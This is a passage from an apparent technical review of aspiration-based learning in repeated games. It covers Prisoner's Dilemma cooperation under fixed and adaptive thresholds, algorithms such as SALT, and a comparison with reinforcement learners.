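The same comparison applies to defectors surrounded by cooperators. In a square block of four defectors, each defector earns b/2 per neighbour, and each cooperator beside the block earns 0.75. If m lies between these two values, cooperators take over the block. A lone defector earns b per neighbour and keeps defecting, which is one reason cooperation can stop just short of 100 percent. If m is above 0.75, a single defecting neighbour makes a cooperator dissatisfied.

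The best threshold depends on the starting configuration. At m = 0.6, an even random start can lead to nearly full cooperation, but a lone block of four cooperators dies out. At m = 0.45 and b = 1.2, such a block can take over the lattice.

Liu and colleagues consider their payoffs fully relevant to the general dilemma, but whether the smallest blocks succeed depends on setting S and P to 0. For a block of four to grow in this way, its members must earn more than the defectors at its edge, which requires 2(R + S) > T + 3P. The Prisoner's Dilemma used elsewhere in this report does not meet this condition. Cooperators in the block would earn 0.25 per neighbour and the defectors at the edge 0.375, so the defectors would meet any threshold that the cooperators met.

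Their results did hold when agents revised at random times instead of simultaneously, which fits the way copying works. Simultaneous revision helps under plain switching because a whole neighbourhood of defectors can start cooperating at once, but under copying they can't, because they have no cooperator to copy.

### When success raises the threshold

A moderate fixed threshold stays the same however well an agent does. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoners Dilemma Game*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2020) instead adjust each agent's threshold after every round, moving it one hundredth of the way towards the payoff the agent has just received. All agents begin with the same threshold, and the game, lattice and copying rule are the same as in the earlier model.

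This small change reverses the most favourable results. The table gives thresholds per neighbour, so each is a quarter of the total-payoff threshold that Shi and colleagues use.

| Initial m | Temptation b | Cooperation with a fixed threshold | Cooperation with an adapting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | any | about 47% | about 47% |
| 0.4 | below 1.6 | about 70% | almost none |
| 0.6 | below 1.2 | nearly 100% | almost none |

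**Stable coexistence** occurs when the initial threshold is at most 0.25. Only cooperators with no cooperating neighbour change strategy, and the population settles before thresholds have moved much.

When m is between 0.25 and 0.5, coexistence depends on the starting conditions. At m = 0.4 and b = 1.2, clusters of cooperators form within about ten rounds and cover most of the lattice by round 100. Their payoffs are high, so their thresholds rise. A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns 1 each round, and after 88 rounds its threshold exceeds 0.75, so a single defecting neighbour is enough to put its payoff below the threshold. By round 200 most thresholds are close to 1, and defectors have taken over nearly everywhere.

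One agent that keeps switching between cooperating and defecting can set off this collapse. An agent with three defecting neighbours and one cooperating neighbour, for example, earns 0.25 per neighbour when it cooperates and 0.3 when it defects. Both are below 0.4, so it keeps switching, which makes its neighbours' payoffs rise and fall. Their thresholds climb above the lower of the two payoffs, so they become dissatisfied and start switching too. The switching eventually reaches cooperators whose thresholds are near 1, and each one that defects makes the next one dissatisfied.

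With these parameters, cooperation could survive only if more than 95 percent of agents cooperated at the start, and it was certain to survive only above 99 percent. This is because a random start with more defectors almost always puts at least one agent in the restless position.

A stronger temptation to defect can prevent the collapse and leave more agents cooperating. If b is at least 1.6, the restless agent earns at least 0.4 when it defects, which satisfies it. It then stops changing and doesn't start the chain reaction, so the population settles with more than 20 percent cooperators.

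When initial thresholds are above 0.5, defection spreads, and cooperators can hardly survive at any b above 1. Starting the spread takes a larger disturbance at m = 0.6 than at m = 0.4. Shi and colleagues describe one disturbance in which nine agents change at b = 1.7 and another in which sixteen change at b = 1.2. When m is above 0.75, a single defector is enough.

They tested only one speed of adjustment. At zero speed their model is the fixed-threshold one, so cooperation must stop surviving at some speed above zero, but their results don't show which. The model does show that high cooperation under win-stay, lose-learn can depend on cooperators not adjusting their thresholds to the payoffs it brings.

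### Extinction and return

On a network, as in a well-mixed population, agents that only copy others can never bring back a strategy that has died out, but agents that switch can, because they don't need another agent to copy. Amaral and colleagues therefore call copying non-innovative and switching innovative.

The same limitation protects cooperators. A dissatisfied cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate has no defector to copy, so it goes on cooperating. Under plain switching it would probably defect and lower its neighbours' payoffs. Copying can therefore eliminate defection from whole regions, which is how it brings cooperation close to 100 percent. Plain switching keeps reintroducing both strategies as long as some agents are dissatisfied.

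Without mutation, a population of imitators ends up with a single strategy, so it is natural to measure how likely each strategy is to take over. Under a noisy aspiration rule, the population never settles permanently on one strategy, and the natural measure is how common each strategy is in the long run. Foster and colleagues therefore had to add mutation to their imitation rules before they could compare them with aspiration rules on the same measure.

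### Dissatisfied imitators in theory

Kroumi (2020), in *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs*, analysed a rule close to win-stay, lose-learn under weak selection. At each step, a random agent compares its payoff with its threshold and keeps its strategy with a probability given by the Fermi function. Otherwise, it copies a neighbour, favouring those with higher payoffs. The threshold depends on the strategy, averaging α_C for cooperators and α_D for defectors, so an agent that changes strategy also changes its threshold.

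The analysis concerns the fixation probability of cooperation, which is the chance that a single cooperator's strategy takes over a population of N agents. If payoffs had no influence, it would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that. In a large well-mixed population, the condition is

R + 2S − T − 2P + (α_D − α_C) > 0.

On a regular graph the weights also depend on the number of neighbours, k. They simplify in a donation game, where a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. With two or more neighbours in a large population, selection favours cooperation if

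α_D − α_C > 3c − 2b/k.

Kroumi's second test is whether a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over the population than a lone defector among cooperators. In a donation game, this test leads to the same inequality.

The usual Prisoner's Dilemma is a donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. The table shows how far apart the two thresholds must be for cooperation in this game. For plain switching, the weak-selection formula gives the gap needed for cooperators to be the majority, if thresholds depend on strategy in the same way.

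| Neighbours | Gap needed when dissatisfied agents copy | Gap needed when they switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Having fewer neighbours makes cooperation easier only when agents copy. Copying makes neighbours alike even when payoffs hardly affect their choices, so cooperators tend to meet each other, and this effect is strongest when each agent has few neighbours. Switching does not make neighbours alike at high noise, so the network does not affect the result. In this game, copying requires a smaller gap than switching only if each agent has two neighbours.

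If cooperators and defectors have the same average threshold, Kroumi's condition does not depend on its value. In the game that Liu and colleagues studied, with four neighbours, selection would favour cooperation for any b below about 1.52, but their simulations ranged from nearly full cooperation to none as the common threshold changed. Under weak selection, "favour" means only that a lone cooperator on a lattice of 10,000 agents has a slightly better than one in 10,000 chance of taking over.

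Kroumi's title says that aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations, but this requires defectors to expect 1.5 more per encounter than cooperators do, which is three times the advantage of defecting. This gap builds a preference for cooperation into the rule, because defecting itself makes an agent harder to satisfy. "Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate" builds in a similar preference by sending dissatisfied agents to one particular strategy.

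Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Population Games With an Aspiration-Based Learning Rule*, studied the opposite rule, under which satisfied agents tend to cooperate and dissatisfied ones to defect. Under weak selection, they found the same condition for cooperation to be more common in well-mixed and structured populations, whether or not cooperators and defectors had the same threshold. With average payoffs and the Fermi function, the condition works out as

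(R + S + T + P)/4 > (α_C + α_D)/2.

In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, the average threshold must be below 0.5. Agents under this rule do not copy anyone, so the network again has no influence at high noise. But the threshold does affect the outcome, even when all agents share the same one, because a satisfied agent now cooperates instead of repeating its last action.

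## Two agents who meet repeatedly, and thresholds that adapt

A threshold rule that leaves a large population mostly defecting can keep two fixed partners cooperating indefinitely. For example, two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with the standard payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and each compares only its latest payoff with a threshold of 2. They reach lasting mutual cooperation from any start if both revise after every round, but may never reach it if they revise one at a time. A threshold that adapts to experience can also lead a pair to cooperate, but this takes longer and requires more conditions to hold.

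### What each threshold does to a pair

At m = 2, an agent is satisfied with a payoff of 5 or 3 and dissatisfied with 1 or 0. Two cooperators earn 3 each and keep cooperating. If only one agent cooperates, it earns 0 and switches, while the defector earns 5 and stays, so both defect in the next round. They then earn 1 each and both switch, so every starting pair of moves leads to lasting mutual cooperation within two rounds.

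Other thresholds give different results, counting an agent that exactly meets its threshold as satisfied:

| Threshold | Satisfactory payoffs | What the pair does | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | all | repeats its first moves forever | depends on the start |
| above 0, up to 1 | 5, 3, 1 | cooperates until anyone defects, then defects forever | 3 before, 1 after |
| above 1, up to 3 | 5, 3 | cooperates from any start | 3 |
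| above 3, up to 5 | 5 | alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 2 |
| above 5 | none | both agents switch every round | 2 or 2.5 |

The threshold thus determines which strategy an agent follows, even though the agent never observes its partner's moves. *Behavior of the aspiration learner in the repeated PD game* likewise matches aspiration levels to approximate strategies. An agent with an aspiration level between 0 and 1 roughly follows grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, and an agent with a level between 1 and 3 roughly follows win-stay, lose-shift.

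These two strategies respond differently to mistakes. Suppose one of two cooperators defects by accident. At m = 2, the pair earns 5 and 0 in that round, 1 and 1 in the next, and then returns to 3 and 3, losing 5 points in total. At m = 1, the pair loses 4 points in every round after the mistake, because both agents are now satisfied with mutual defection.

Simultaneous win-stay, lose-shift is therefore robust to noise. At θ = 0.2, with the plain Fermi function, an agent, satisfied or not, makes the "wrong" choice at most once in 150 revisions, and the pair cooperates 98 percent of the time in the long run.

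### Revising one at a time

If one randomly chosen agent revises at each step, still with m = 2 and no noise, a pair that starts from mutual defection never reaches mutual cooperation, as in the earlier example of asynchronous updating. The pair moves back and forth between mutual defection and a state in which one agent cooperates and earns 0 while the other defects and earns 5.

Mutual defection lasts for one step and the unequal state for two on average, so the pair spends a third of its time in mutual defection and two thirds in the unequal state. Only one agent cooperates in the unequal state, so the overall cooperation rate is one third. Each agent averages 2 per step instead of 3. Strict alternation between the agents gives the same averages.

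Without noise, a pair that starts out cooperating keeps cooperating. At θ = 0.2, one agent will defect by accident after about 150 revisions. The exploited agent then defects too, and mutual cooperation almost never returns, because that would require an agent earning 5 to switch. In the long run the pair cooperates 33 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent when both revise together.

Du and colleagues' equation for the long-run distribution also covers a pair of agents if N is set to 2, so the one-half limit on cooperation applies to a pair too, provided its members revise one at a time. The equation assumes that the number of cooperators changes by one at a time. If both agents revise simultaneously, they can both switch at once, and the limit no longer applies.

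### Why a fixed partner makes the difference

Timing is only half of the explanation. Suppose all agents in a large population revise together after every round, with m = 2 as before, but each meets a new random partner every time. Cooperators stay if they met a cooperator, and defectors switch if they met a defector, so a share ρ of cooperators becomes

ρ² + (1 − ρ)²

in the next round. Full cooperation is a steady state of this equation, but an unstable one. If 1 percent of agents defect, the defectors' share roughly doubles each round at first, and after eight rounds about half the population is defecting. It stays at one half.

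When an agent defects against a fixed partner that cooperates, the partner earns 0 and soon starts defecting too. This reduces the first agent's payoff from 5 to 1, so it switches back to cooperating. Among strangers, the exploited agent also starts defecting, but against somebody else. The original defector will probably meet another cooperator, earn 5 again and keep defecting.

Averaging payoffs over the whole population, as Aguilar-Janita and colleagues do, weakens the link further. One defector among a thousand cooperators lowers each cooperator's average by about 0.003, so nobody responds to it. The table gives long-run cooperation, calculated from the switching probabilities, for the same payoffs with m = 2 and θ = 0.2.

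| Whom an agent plays | Who revises | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The same partner every round | both together | 98% |
| The same partner every round | one at a time | 33% |
| A new random partner every round | all together or one at a time | 50% |
| Everyone, with payoffs averaged | one at a time | 27% |

A large population with averaged payoffs can jump from full defection to full cooperation if every agent revises at the same moment, since all of them are dissatisfied. But it can't correct a lone defector afterwards. Defectors would accumulate through mistakes, and the cooperators wouldn't become dissatisfied until defectors made up a third of the population.

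### Letting the threshold follow experience

A fixed threshold of 2 works well when both agents use it, but fails against a partner that always defects. The agent is dissatisfied with payoffs of both 0 and 1, so it alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 0.5, while its partner averages 3. The agent would average 1 if it always defected. The threshold also has to lie between P and R, and an agent that does not know the game cannot work out that range.

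An adaptive threshold addresses both problems. The usual formula moves an agent's aspiration A towards its latest payoff π after each round:

new A = λA + (1 − λ)π.

The persistence λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.99, the latest payoff has a weight of 1 percent. Against a constant defector, the aspiration falls until a payoff of 1 satisfies the agent, which then defects permanently.

However, adaptation can also sustain defection. Two agents that defect for a long time come to expect a payoff of 1, and then neither has a reason to change. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) shows that each steady state of such learning processes is either Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would help one agent without hurting the other, or a "protected" Nash equilibrium, which is roughly one where a partner's deviation cannot hurt an agent.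 Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is protected because a partner can deviate only by cooperating, which helps the other agent. The steady state a pair reaches depends on its initial aspirations.

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, removed this dependence by adding small random shocks to aspirations. In their model, two agents play a two-action game repeatedly. An agent repeats its action if its payoff meets its aspiration, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations follow payoffs, except when an occasional shock moves them to a random nearby value. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both agents eventually cooperate most of the time. The result covers the Prisoner's Dilemma as well as games of coordination and common interest.

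### Why trembles favour cooperation

*Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) explains the logic for a bargaining game, and it also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents begin by defecting, and each expects 1. If a tremble raises one agent's aspiration, that agent becomes slightly dissatisfied and may try cooperating. It earns 0, but its partner earns 5, which raises the partner's aspiration above 1. When the first agent returns to defecting, the partner may then be dissatisfied too. If both switch to cooperating in the same round, each earns 3, which is more than either expected, so they keep cooperating and their aspirations rise towards 3.

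The reverse change is much harder. Suppose both agents cooperate and expect 3, and a tremble leads one of them to defect. Soon both are defecting and earning 1, well below what they expect. For mutual defection to last, their aspirations must fall almost to 1 before both agents happen to cooperate in the same round.

Slow adjustment makes that unlikely. If each dissatisfied agent switches with a probability of 0.3, a pair with aspirations between 1 and 3 takes about 27 rounds on average to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. At λ = 0.99, it takes 69 rounds of uninterrupted mutual defection to lower an aspiration from 3 to 2, and by then fewer than one pair in ten would not yet have reached mutual cooperation. At λ = 0.8, the same fall takes about three rounds, so the agents can easily lower their aspirations before they reach mutual cooperation.

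Dissatisfied agents must also sometimes repeat their last action. Napel's version of the model ensures this through inertia, a minimum probability of repeating an action however disappointing it was. Without inertia, two agents could keep switching at the same time and miss the outcome that would satisfy both.

This argument again depends on both agents revising at the same time. An agent that earns 5 is satisfied unless a tremble has pushed its aspiration above the highest possible payoff, so a pair can enter mutual cooperation only if both switch from defection at once. Adapting the threshold therefore does not help agents that revise one at a time reach mutual cooperation.

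The theorem describes the very long run. If each agent's aspiration trembles once in a thousand rounds, and half of the trembles are upward, a pair stuck in mutual defection waits a thousand rounds on average for the first upward tremble, and many upward trembles will not lead to cooperation. Making trembles rarer makes cooperation more stable once a pair has reached it, but it also keeps a pair that starts in mutual defection there for longer.

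In the bargaining game, one player makes either a fair offer, which gives both players 2, or a low offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder refuses it, both get nothing. The share of time spent in disagreement goes to zero as trembles become rare and adjustment becomes slow. Napel tested how much those limits matter by simulating 20 million rounds with fast adjustment (λ = 0.8) and frequent trembles (one round in twenty). The players still ended up in disagreement only 1.5 percent of the time. They made the fair division in about 62 percent of rounds and the unequal one in 37 percent.

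Efficiency alone does not determine how the players divide the payoff. Napel proved that either division, or a mixture of both, can prevail in the long run, depending on how the trembles are distributed. In the simulations, players did better if they adjusted their aspirations more slowly than their partners or experienced more frequent and larger trembles. A player also gained by being more reluctant to switch after a large disappointment, but when both players were reluctant, they disagreed more often and their combined payoff fell.

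Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, found that the original proof wrongly assumes the process has a certain smoothness property. They replaced that step with an argument that does not need the property and extended the analysis to any number of agents and actions.

### Games and matchings in which adaptation falls short

Posch and colleagues asked when selection or learning, acting on the aspiration level, can make satisficing efficient. Their analysis of two-player, two-action games suggests that in a large variety of social interactions, rules based only on an agent's own payoff are not enough for efficiency. This result is compatible with Karandikar and colleagues' theorem, which, as Napel notes, concerns symmetric games with only one efficient outcome. The theorem also relies on trembles and on switching that becomes more likely the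 further an agent's payoff falls below its aspiration.

Adaptation can go wrong even in a Prisoner's Dilemma under a strict rule that makes dissatisfied agents always switch. Suppose two agents cooperate and expect 3, and one defects by mistake. Let w = 1 − λ be the weight of the latest payoff. Earning 5 raises the defector's aspiration to 3 + 2w. In the next round both agents defect and earn 1, which lowers the first defector's aspiration to 3 − 2w². Mutual cooperation is then good enough again, and the pair returns to it.

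If T is 5.5 instead of 5, the pair does not settle back into cooperation. With w = 0.1, the defector's aspiration is still 3.025 when the two return to cooperation. The payoff of 3 falls short of that, so the defector defects again, and the pair enters a cycle of three rounds: mutual cooperation, exploitation and mutual defection. The exploiter averages about 3.17 and its partner about 1.33. The partner's aspiration falls with its payoffs, so the partner stays satisfied with mutual cooperation and keeps being exploited.

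For small w, the outcome depends on whether T + P exceeds 2R. If it does, defecting once and then going through one round of mutual defection yields more than two rounds of cooperation, and the exploiter's aspiration adjusts to that higher payoff. Under Karandikar and colleagues' rule, switching is graded, so an agent that misses its aspiration by only 0.025 would rarely switch. Its aspiration would have time to drift back to 3, which protects cooperation from small shortfalls.

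*Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) also examines single mistakes. It follows pairs of learners in which one makes a wrong move in a chosen round. Their aspirations start below P, between P and R, or above R. The paper also lets evolution act on both the initial aspiration and the speed at which agents adjust it, including in a version where learning has a cost. A designer has to choose both as well, because neither is enough to determine the outcome by itself.

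Adaptive thresholds also produce less cooperation when agents keep changing partners. In Palomino and Vega-Redondo's *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (1999), members of a large population meet new partners every period and share one aspiration level, which follows a population statistic such as the average payoff. Agents whose payoff falls short of that level are more likely to switch actions when the shortfall is larger. If they respond strongly enough to the shortfall, some of the population keeps cooperating, but always less than half.

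With the payoffs used above, the average payoff lies between 1 and 3 as long as some agents cooperate and some defect, so the dissatisfied agents are cooperators who met a defector and defectors who met another defector. These cooperators earned 0 and these defectors earned 1, so the cooperators switch more readily. This keeps cooperators in the minority, for the same reason as under the one-half limit. If the probability of switching is proportional to the shortfall, cooperation settles at about 31 percent.

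Responsiveness matters when cooperators are rare. The average payoff is then only slightly above 1, so defectors who meet defectors are slightly dissatisfied. If they ignore such small shortfalls, too few of them try cooperating to make up for the cooperators who switch to defecting.

### An algorithm built on falling aspirations

Engineers have turned the same idea into learning algorithms for agents that know very little about their situation. Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich developed one called SALT. An agent using it knows its own actions and sees its own payoffs, but it doesn't know what other agents do or earn, or even whether there are any.

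Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, started from a simpler method, the S-algorithm. Its steps are:

1. Begin with a high aspiration.
2. Repeat the last action if its payoff met the aspiration. Otherwise pick one of all available actions at random, which may be the same one again.
3. Move the aspiration towards the payoff just received, using the formula above.

The agents' aspirations fall while they search. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents with λ = 0.99 that start with aspirations of 5 average about 2 per round and take roughly 110 rounds to lower their aspirations to 3. Mutual cooperation then satisfies both, and they find it within about eight more rounds on average. Their aspirations barely change in that time, so they are unlikely to settle for mutual defection first. High initial aspirations therefore lead the agents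 to cooperation, as trembles do in the theorem, but much faster.

Crandall and Goodrich judge algorithms by efficiency and security. An algorithm is *efficient* if agents that all use it learn a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome. It is *secure* if its average payoff is nearly as high as the maximin value, the most an agent can guarantee itself with a single action whatever others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this value is 1, the payoff for mutual defection, so security only rules out doing worse than mutual defection.

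Every two-player game has a range of aspirations that leads the S-algorithm to an efficient outcome with high probability, and slower adjustment can bring that probability close to 1. Most larger games have such a range too. Crandall and Goodrich randomly generated games with three agents and two actions each, and found no such range in 2.6 percent of the games with two possible payoffs and 0.4 percent of those with ten.

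The algorithm is not secure, because a hostile partner can "pump" its aspiration. The partner exploits the agent until its aspiration is low, then lets the agent earn good payoffs until its safe action no longer meets its aspiration and it starts experimenting again. In one zero-sum game, an ordinary learning algorithm learned to exploit an S-agent with λ = 0.99 without access to the agent's aspiration. At λ = 0.999, the S-agent avoided this and earned more than its maximin value.

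SALT stands for "S-algorithm with Learned Trembles". Its agents occasionally reset their aspirations, record the average payoff that follows each reset, and increasingly choose the values with the highest averages. If an agent resets its aspiration to its maximin value or lower, it plays its safest action until the next reset. Crandall and Goodrich proved that this makes SALT secure against any partner, under assumptions about its settings. An exploited agent learns that high aspirations bring low payoffs, and eventually it always plays its safest action.

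The evidence that S-agents reach efficient outcomes comes from experiments. The most relevant is a public goods game in which agents divide resources between themselves and the group. Each earns 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes fully. S-agents that started with high enough aspirations usually learned to contribute everything. But when three agents had to estimate the highest payoff during trial periods of different lengths, their average payoff was only about 0.85. Their aspirations no longer fell at the same time, so an agent could settle for a lower payoff before the others were ready to cooperate.

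SALT removed this dependence on a common start and was efficient in the three-agent game. Its payoffs fell sharply as the number of agents increased to nine, though less so when the agents took longer to decide which aspirations worked best. These results come from the last 10,000 of 800,000 rounds, and many real interactions would end long before that.

In two-player games, the satisficing algorithms compared well with other algorithms that use the same information. In a Stag Hunt with a heavy penalty for failed coordination, S-agents earned the best payoff of 100 each, while the three rival algorithms earned the safe payoff of 50. In random games with five actions, pairs of S-agents that started at their highest payoff settled within about 100 rounds in all 50 games, whereas the rivals had not settled after 15,000. SALT learned more slowly than the S-algorithm but eventually matched or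 beat it.

Crandall and Goodrich also simulated populations in which more successful algorithms spread. When pairs played random games, SALT took over the whole population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the S-algorithm ended with 84 percent of the population and SALT with 16 percent, because SALT's continued trembles slightly lowered its payoffs. This result favours the S-algorithm, which is less secure, but none of its competitors was designed to exploit it.

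Both algorithms can only settle on fixed actions, so they cannot learn to take turns. In one game, the agents could each earn 50 on average by taking turns to win, but S-agents never settled and earned about 33. In purely competitive games, SALT lost slightly, on average, to two of the three rivals.

### Many agents and distributed control

Chasparis and colleagues had engineering problems in mind, such as radio nodes that must form a network or share a channel without a central controller. Their agents follow essentially the same rule as Karandikar and colleagues' two players, except that a dissatisfied agent may have several other actions to try.

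The guarantee is that, as trembles become rare, the agents spend nearly all their time in states where everyone repeats an action and expects exactly the payoff it brings. If aspirations also adjust very slowly, then in a class of coordination games the agents spend nearly all of that time in the best outcomes, provided the trembles are small enough and one of two further conditions holds. Either the agents' payoffs in any one outcome differ by less than the loss from leaving the best outcomes, or every best outcome gives each agent its highest possible payoff.

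These games must contain a set of outcomes that every agent prefers to all the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such set. Mutual cooperation alone does not qualify because an exploiter earns 5 instead of 3, and adding the exploitative outcomes does not help because the victim prefers mutual defection. This theorem therefore does not show that the cooperation proved for two adaptive agents in the dilemma also holds for many.

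In a simulation, Chasparis and colleagues let six nodes choose links to their two nearest neighbours. A node gained 1 for every other node that could reach it and lost 1/8 for each link it made. The best network is a ring in which every node has one link and earns 4.875. With a weight of 0.001 on the latest payoff, aspirations converged to 4.875, and the share of rounds in which the nodes kept to the ring approached 100 percent. The theorem does not strictly cover this game, because some other networks give certain nodes the same payoff as the ring, so the simulation suggests that the result holds more widely than the proof shows.

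Only one node can transmit successfully on a shared channel at a time, so an efficient arrangement could be unfair, with the same node transmitting every time. Chasparis and colleagues show that in symmetric coordination games, which include channel sharing, their agents get the most rewarding outcomes equally often over time. This addresses a weakness of the S-algorithm, although the agents do it by moving between outcomes over long periods, without agreeing to take turns.

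Other algorithms change what an agent compares its payoff with. Chasparis and colleagues describe one in which each agent remembers its latest satisfactory action and payoff and uses that payoff as its aspiration. This algorithm leads the agents to maximise their total payoff in almost all games, including those with many agents. In *Average Testing and the Efficient Boundary* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2011), each of two agents tries a strategy for a block of rounds, keeps it if it beats the agent's long-run average payoff by a fixed margin, and otherwise picks its next one at random. In generic two-player games with long enough blocks, average payoffs almost surely approach the Pareto-efficient boundary. Trying a strategy for a whole block gives the partner time to react, so an agent judges a defection partly by the retaliation that follows.

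### Unequal partners

Reciprocity works best when each agent can affect the other about equally. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2024), in *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration-driven learning*, studied agents whose influence on each other is unequal. Most earlier research on inequality had agents learn by comparing payoffs, which requires them to know one another's strategies. Aspiration-driven agents do not need to infer strategies, which Chen and colleagues point out is difficult even with a complete record of past moves.

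A shared threshold can still keep two agents from returning to cooperation if their payoffs differ in scale. Suppose one agent's payoffs are doubled to 10, 6, 2 and 0, while the other's remain 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both agents have a threshold of 2 and revise their actions at the same time. Mutual cooperation satisfies both, but the richer agent is also satisfied with the 2 it gets from mutual defection. After any defection, the richer agent therefore settles into defecting every round, while the poorer one alternates between cooperating and defecting. The richer agent then averages 6, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation, while the poorer one averages 0.5 instead of 3.

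If the common threshold is 4, the poorer agent is dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation and keeps disrupting it. The pair then repeats a three-round cycle in which the poorer agent averages 3 and the richer one 2.67. A common threshold supports lasting cooperation from every starting point only if it is above 2 and no higher than 3. If the richer agent's payoffs were three times as large as the poorer one's, no common threshold would work.

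Separate thresholds of 4 for the richer agent and 2 for the poorer one would solve this problem by restoring win-stay, lose-shift. Agents whose aspirations follow their own payoffs could find suitable levels without knowing that one is richer. They would still need to start with high enough aspirations or tremble often enough to avoid settling for mutual defection, and both would have to revise in the same round.

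## How reinforcement learners differ from a threshold rule

Software agents that learn from their payoffs usually use reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely after it has earned a high payoff. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues leave it out of their model, whose agents have only a current strategy and a shared threshold. Three common kinds of learner differ from these agents to different degrees. Bush–Mosteller learners have an aspiration level, Q-learners have none, and policy-gradient learners often have a baseline that resembles one. All three can respond to a low payoff by trying another action, but few of the predictions about freezing, coexistence and jumps apply to them unchanged.

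### One poor payoff under each rule

Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 has just defected and earned 1, when it expected 2. Under the threshold rule with m = 2 and θ = 0.2, it switches to cooperation with probability 0.993.

A Bush–Mosteller learner has a probability q of repeating its last action. In the version that Masuda and Nakamura (2010) studied in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, the payoff π and the aspiration A produce a stimulus

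s = tanh(β(π − A)),

where β is the learner's sensitivity. After a satisfactory payoff, q rises to q + (1 − q)s. After a disappointing one, s is negative and q falls to q + qs. The aspiration then moves a fraction h of the way towards the payoff.

A Q-learner instead estimates the long-run value of each action. After each payoff it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α)Q + α[(1 − δ)π + δ·max Q′].

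Here α is the learning rate, δ is the weight on the future, and max Q′ is the highest estimate in the next situation. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) uses this scaling, which keeps the estimates in the same units as the payoffs. Apart from occasional exploration, the agent takes the action with the higher estimate.

A policy-gradient learner has a numerical preference for each action and converts these preferences into probabilities. *REINFORCE*, the standard algorithm of this kind, changes the preference for the chosen action by α(π − baseline)(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing that action. With two actions, the other preference changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) applies REINFORCE to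 total payoffs over several rounds, but one round is enough for the comparison with a threshold rule.

| Rule | Chance of cooperating before | Chance after | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, m = 2, θ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.993 | nothing |
| Bush–Mosteller, β = 3, h = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.998 | aspiration falls from 2 to 1.7 |
| Bush–Mosteller, β = 0.3, h = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | aspiration falls from 2 to 1.7 |
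| Q-learning, α = 0.1, δ = 0.6, estimates 2 (defect) and 1.5 (cooperate) | 0 | 0 | estimate for defecting falls to 1.96 |
| Policy gradient, α = 0.1, baseline 2 | 0.5 | 0.525 | baseline falls if it is a running average |
| Policy gradient, α = 0.1, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.475 | nothing |

The Q-learner tries cooperation only after 17 payoffs of 1 in a row have lowered its estimate for defecting below 1.5. With a baseline of 0, the value Russell and colleagues use, the policy-gradient learner treats a payoff of 1 as a success and becomes more likely to defect.

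The next table sets the assumptions of the shared-threshold model against each learner.

| Assumption | Bush–Mosteller | Q-learning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is fixed | fails if h is above 0 | there is no threshold | fails if the baseline follows payoffs |
| All agents share it | fails | there is no threshold | fails |
| An agent remembers only its strategy | fails | fails | fails |
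| There is a single alternative | holds with two actions | not needed | not needed |
| Switching ignores what the alternative would earn | holds | fails | holds for one step, fails on average |

With more than two actions, even a population of permanently dissatisfied agents would not be half cooperative. If they chose at random among four actions, only one of them cooperative, a quarter of the agents would cooperate.

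### When aspirations follow payoffs

In a large population, letting the threshold move is enough to end both coexistence and the threshold-pinned state. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, a threshold m between 0 and 0.75 can pin cooperation at 2m/3, which is also each agent's average payoff over time. If aspirations slowly follow payoffs, they fall towards two thirds of their current level, and cooperation falls with them. Without noise, both approach zero, halving about every 210 updates when each new payoff has a weight of 0.01. A coexisting population with m = 0.8 has an average payoff of only 0.5, so its aspirations soon drop below 0.75 and the same decline begins.

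Frozen populations lose their margin of safety as aspirations rise. At m = 0 and an even split, cooperators earn 0.25 and could lose all of it before becoming dissatisfied. Once their aspirations have risen to 0.25, any drop in payoff makes them dissatisfied.

Private aspirations also blur the jumps, because agents become dissatisfied one after another and a large drop can break up into many small ones.

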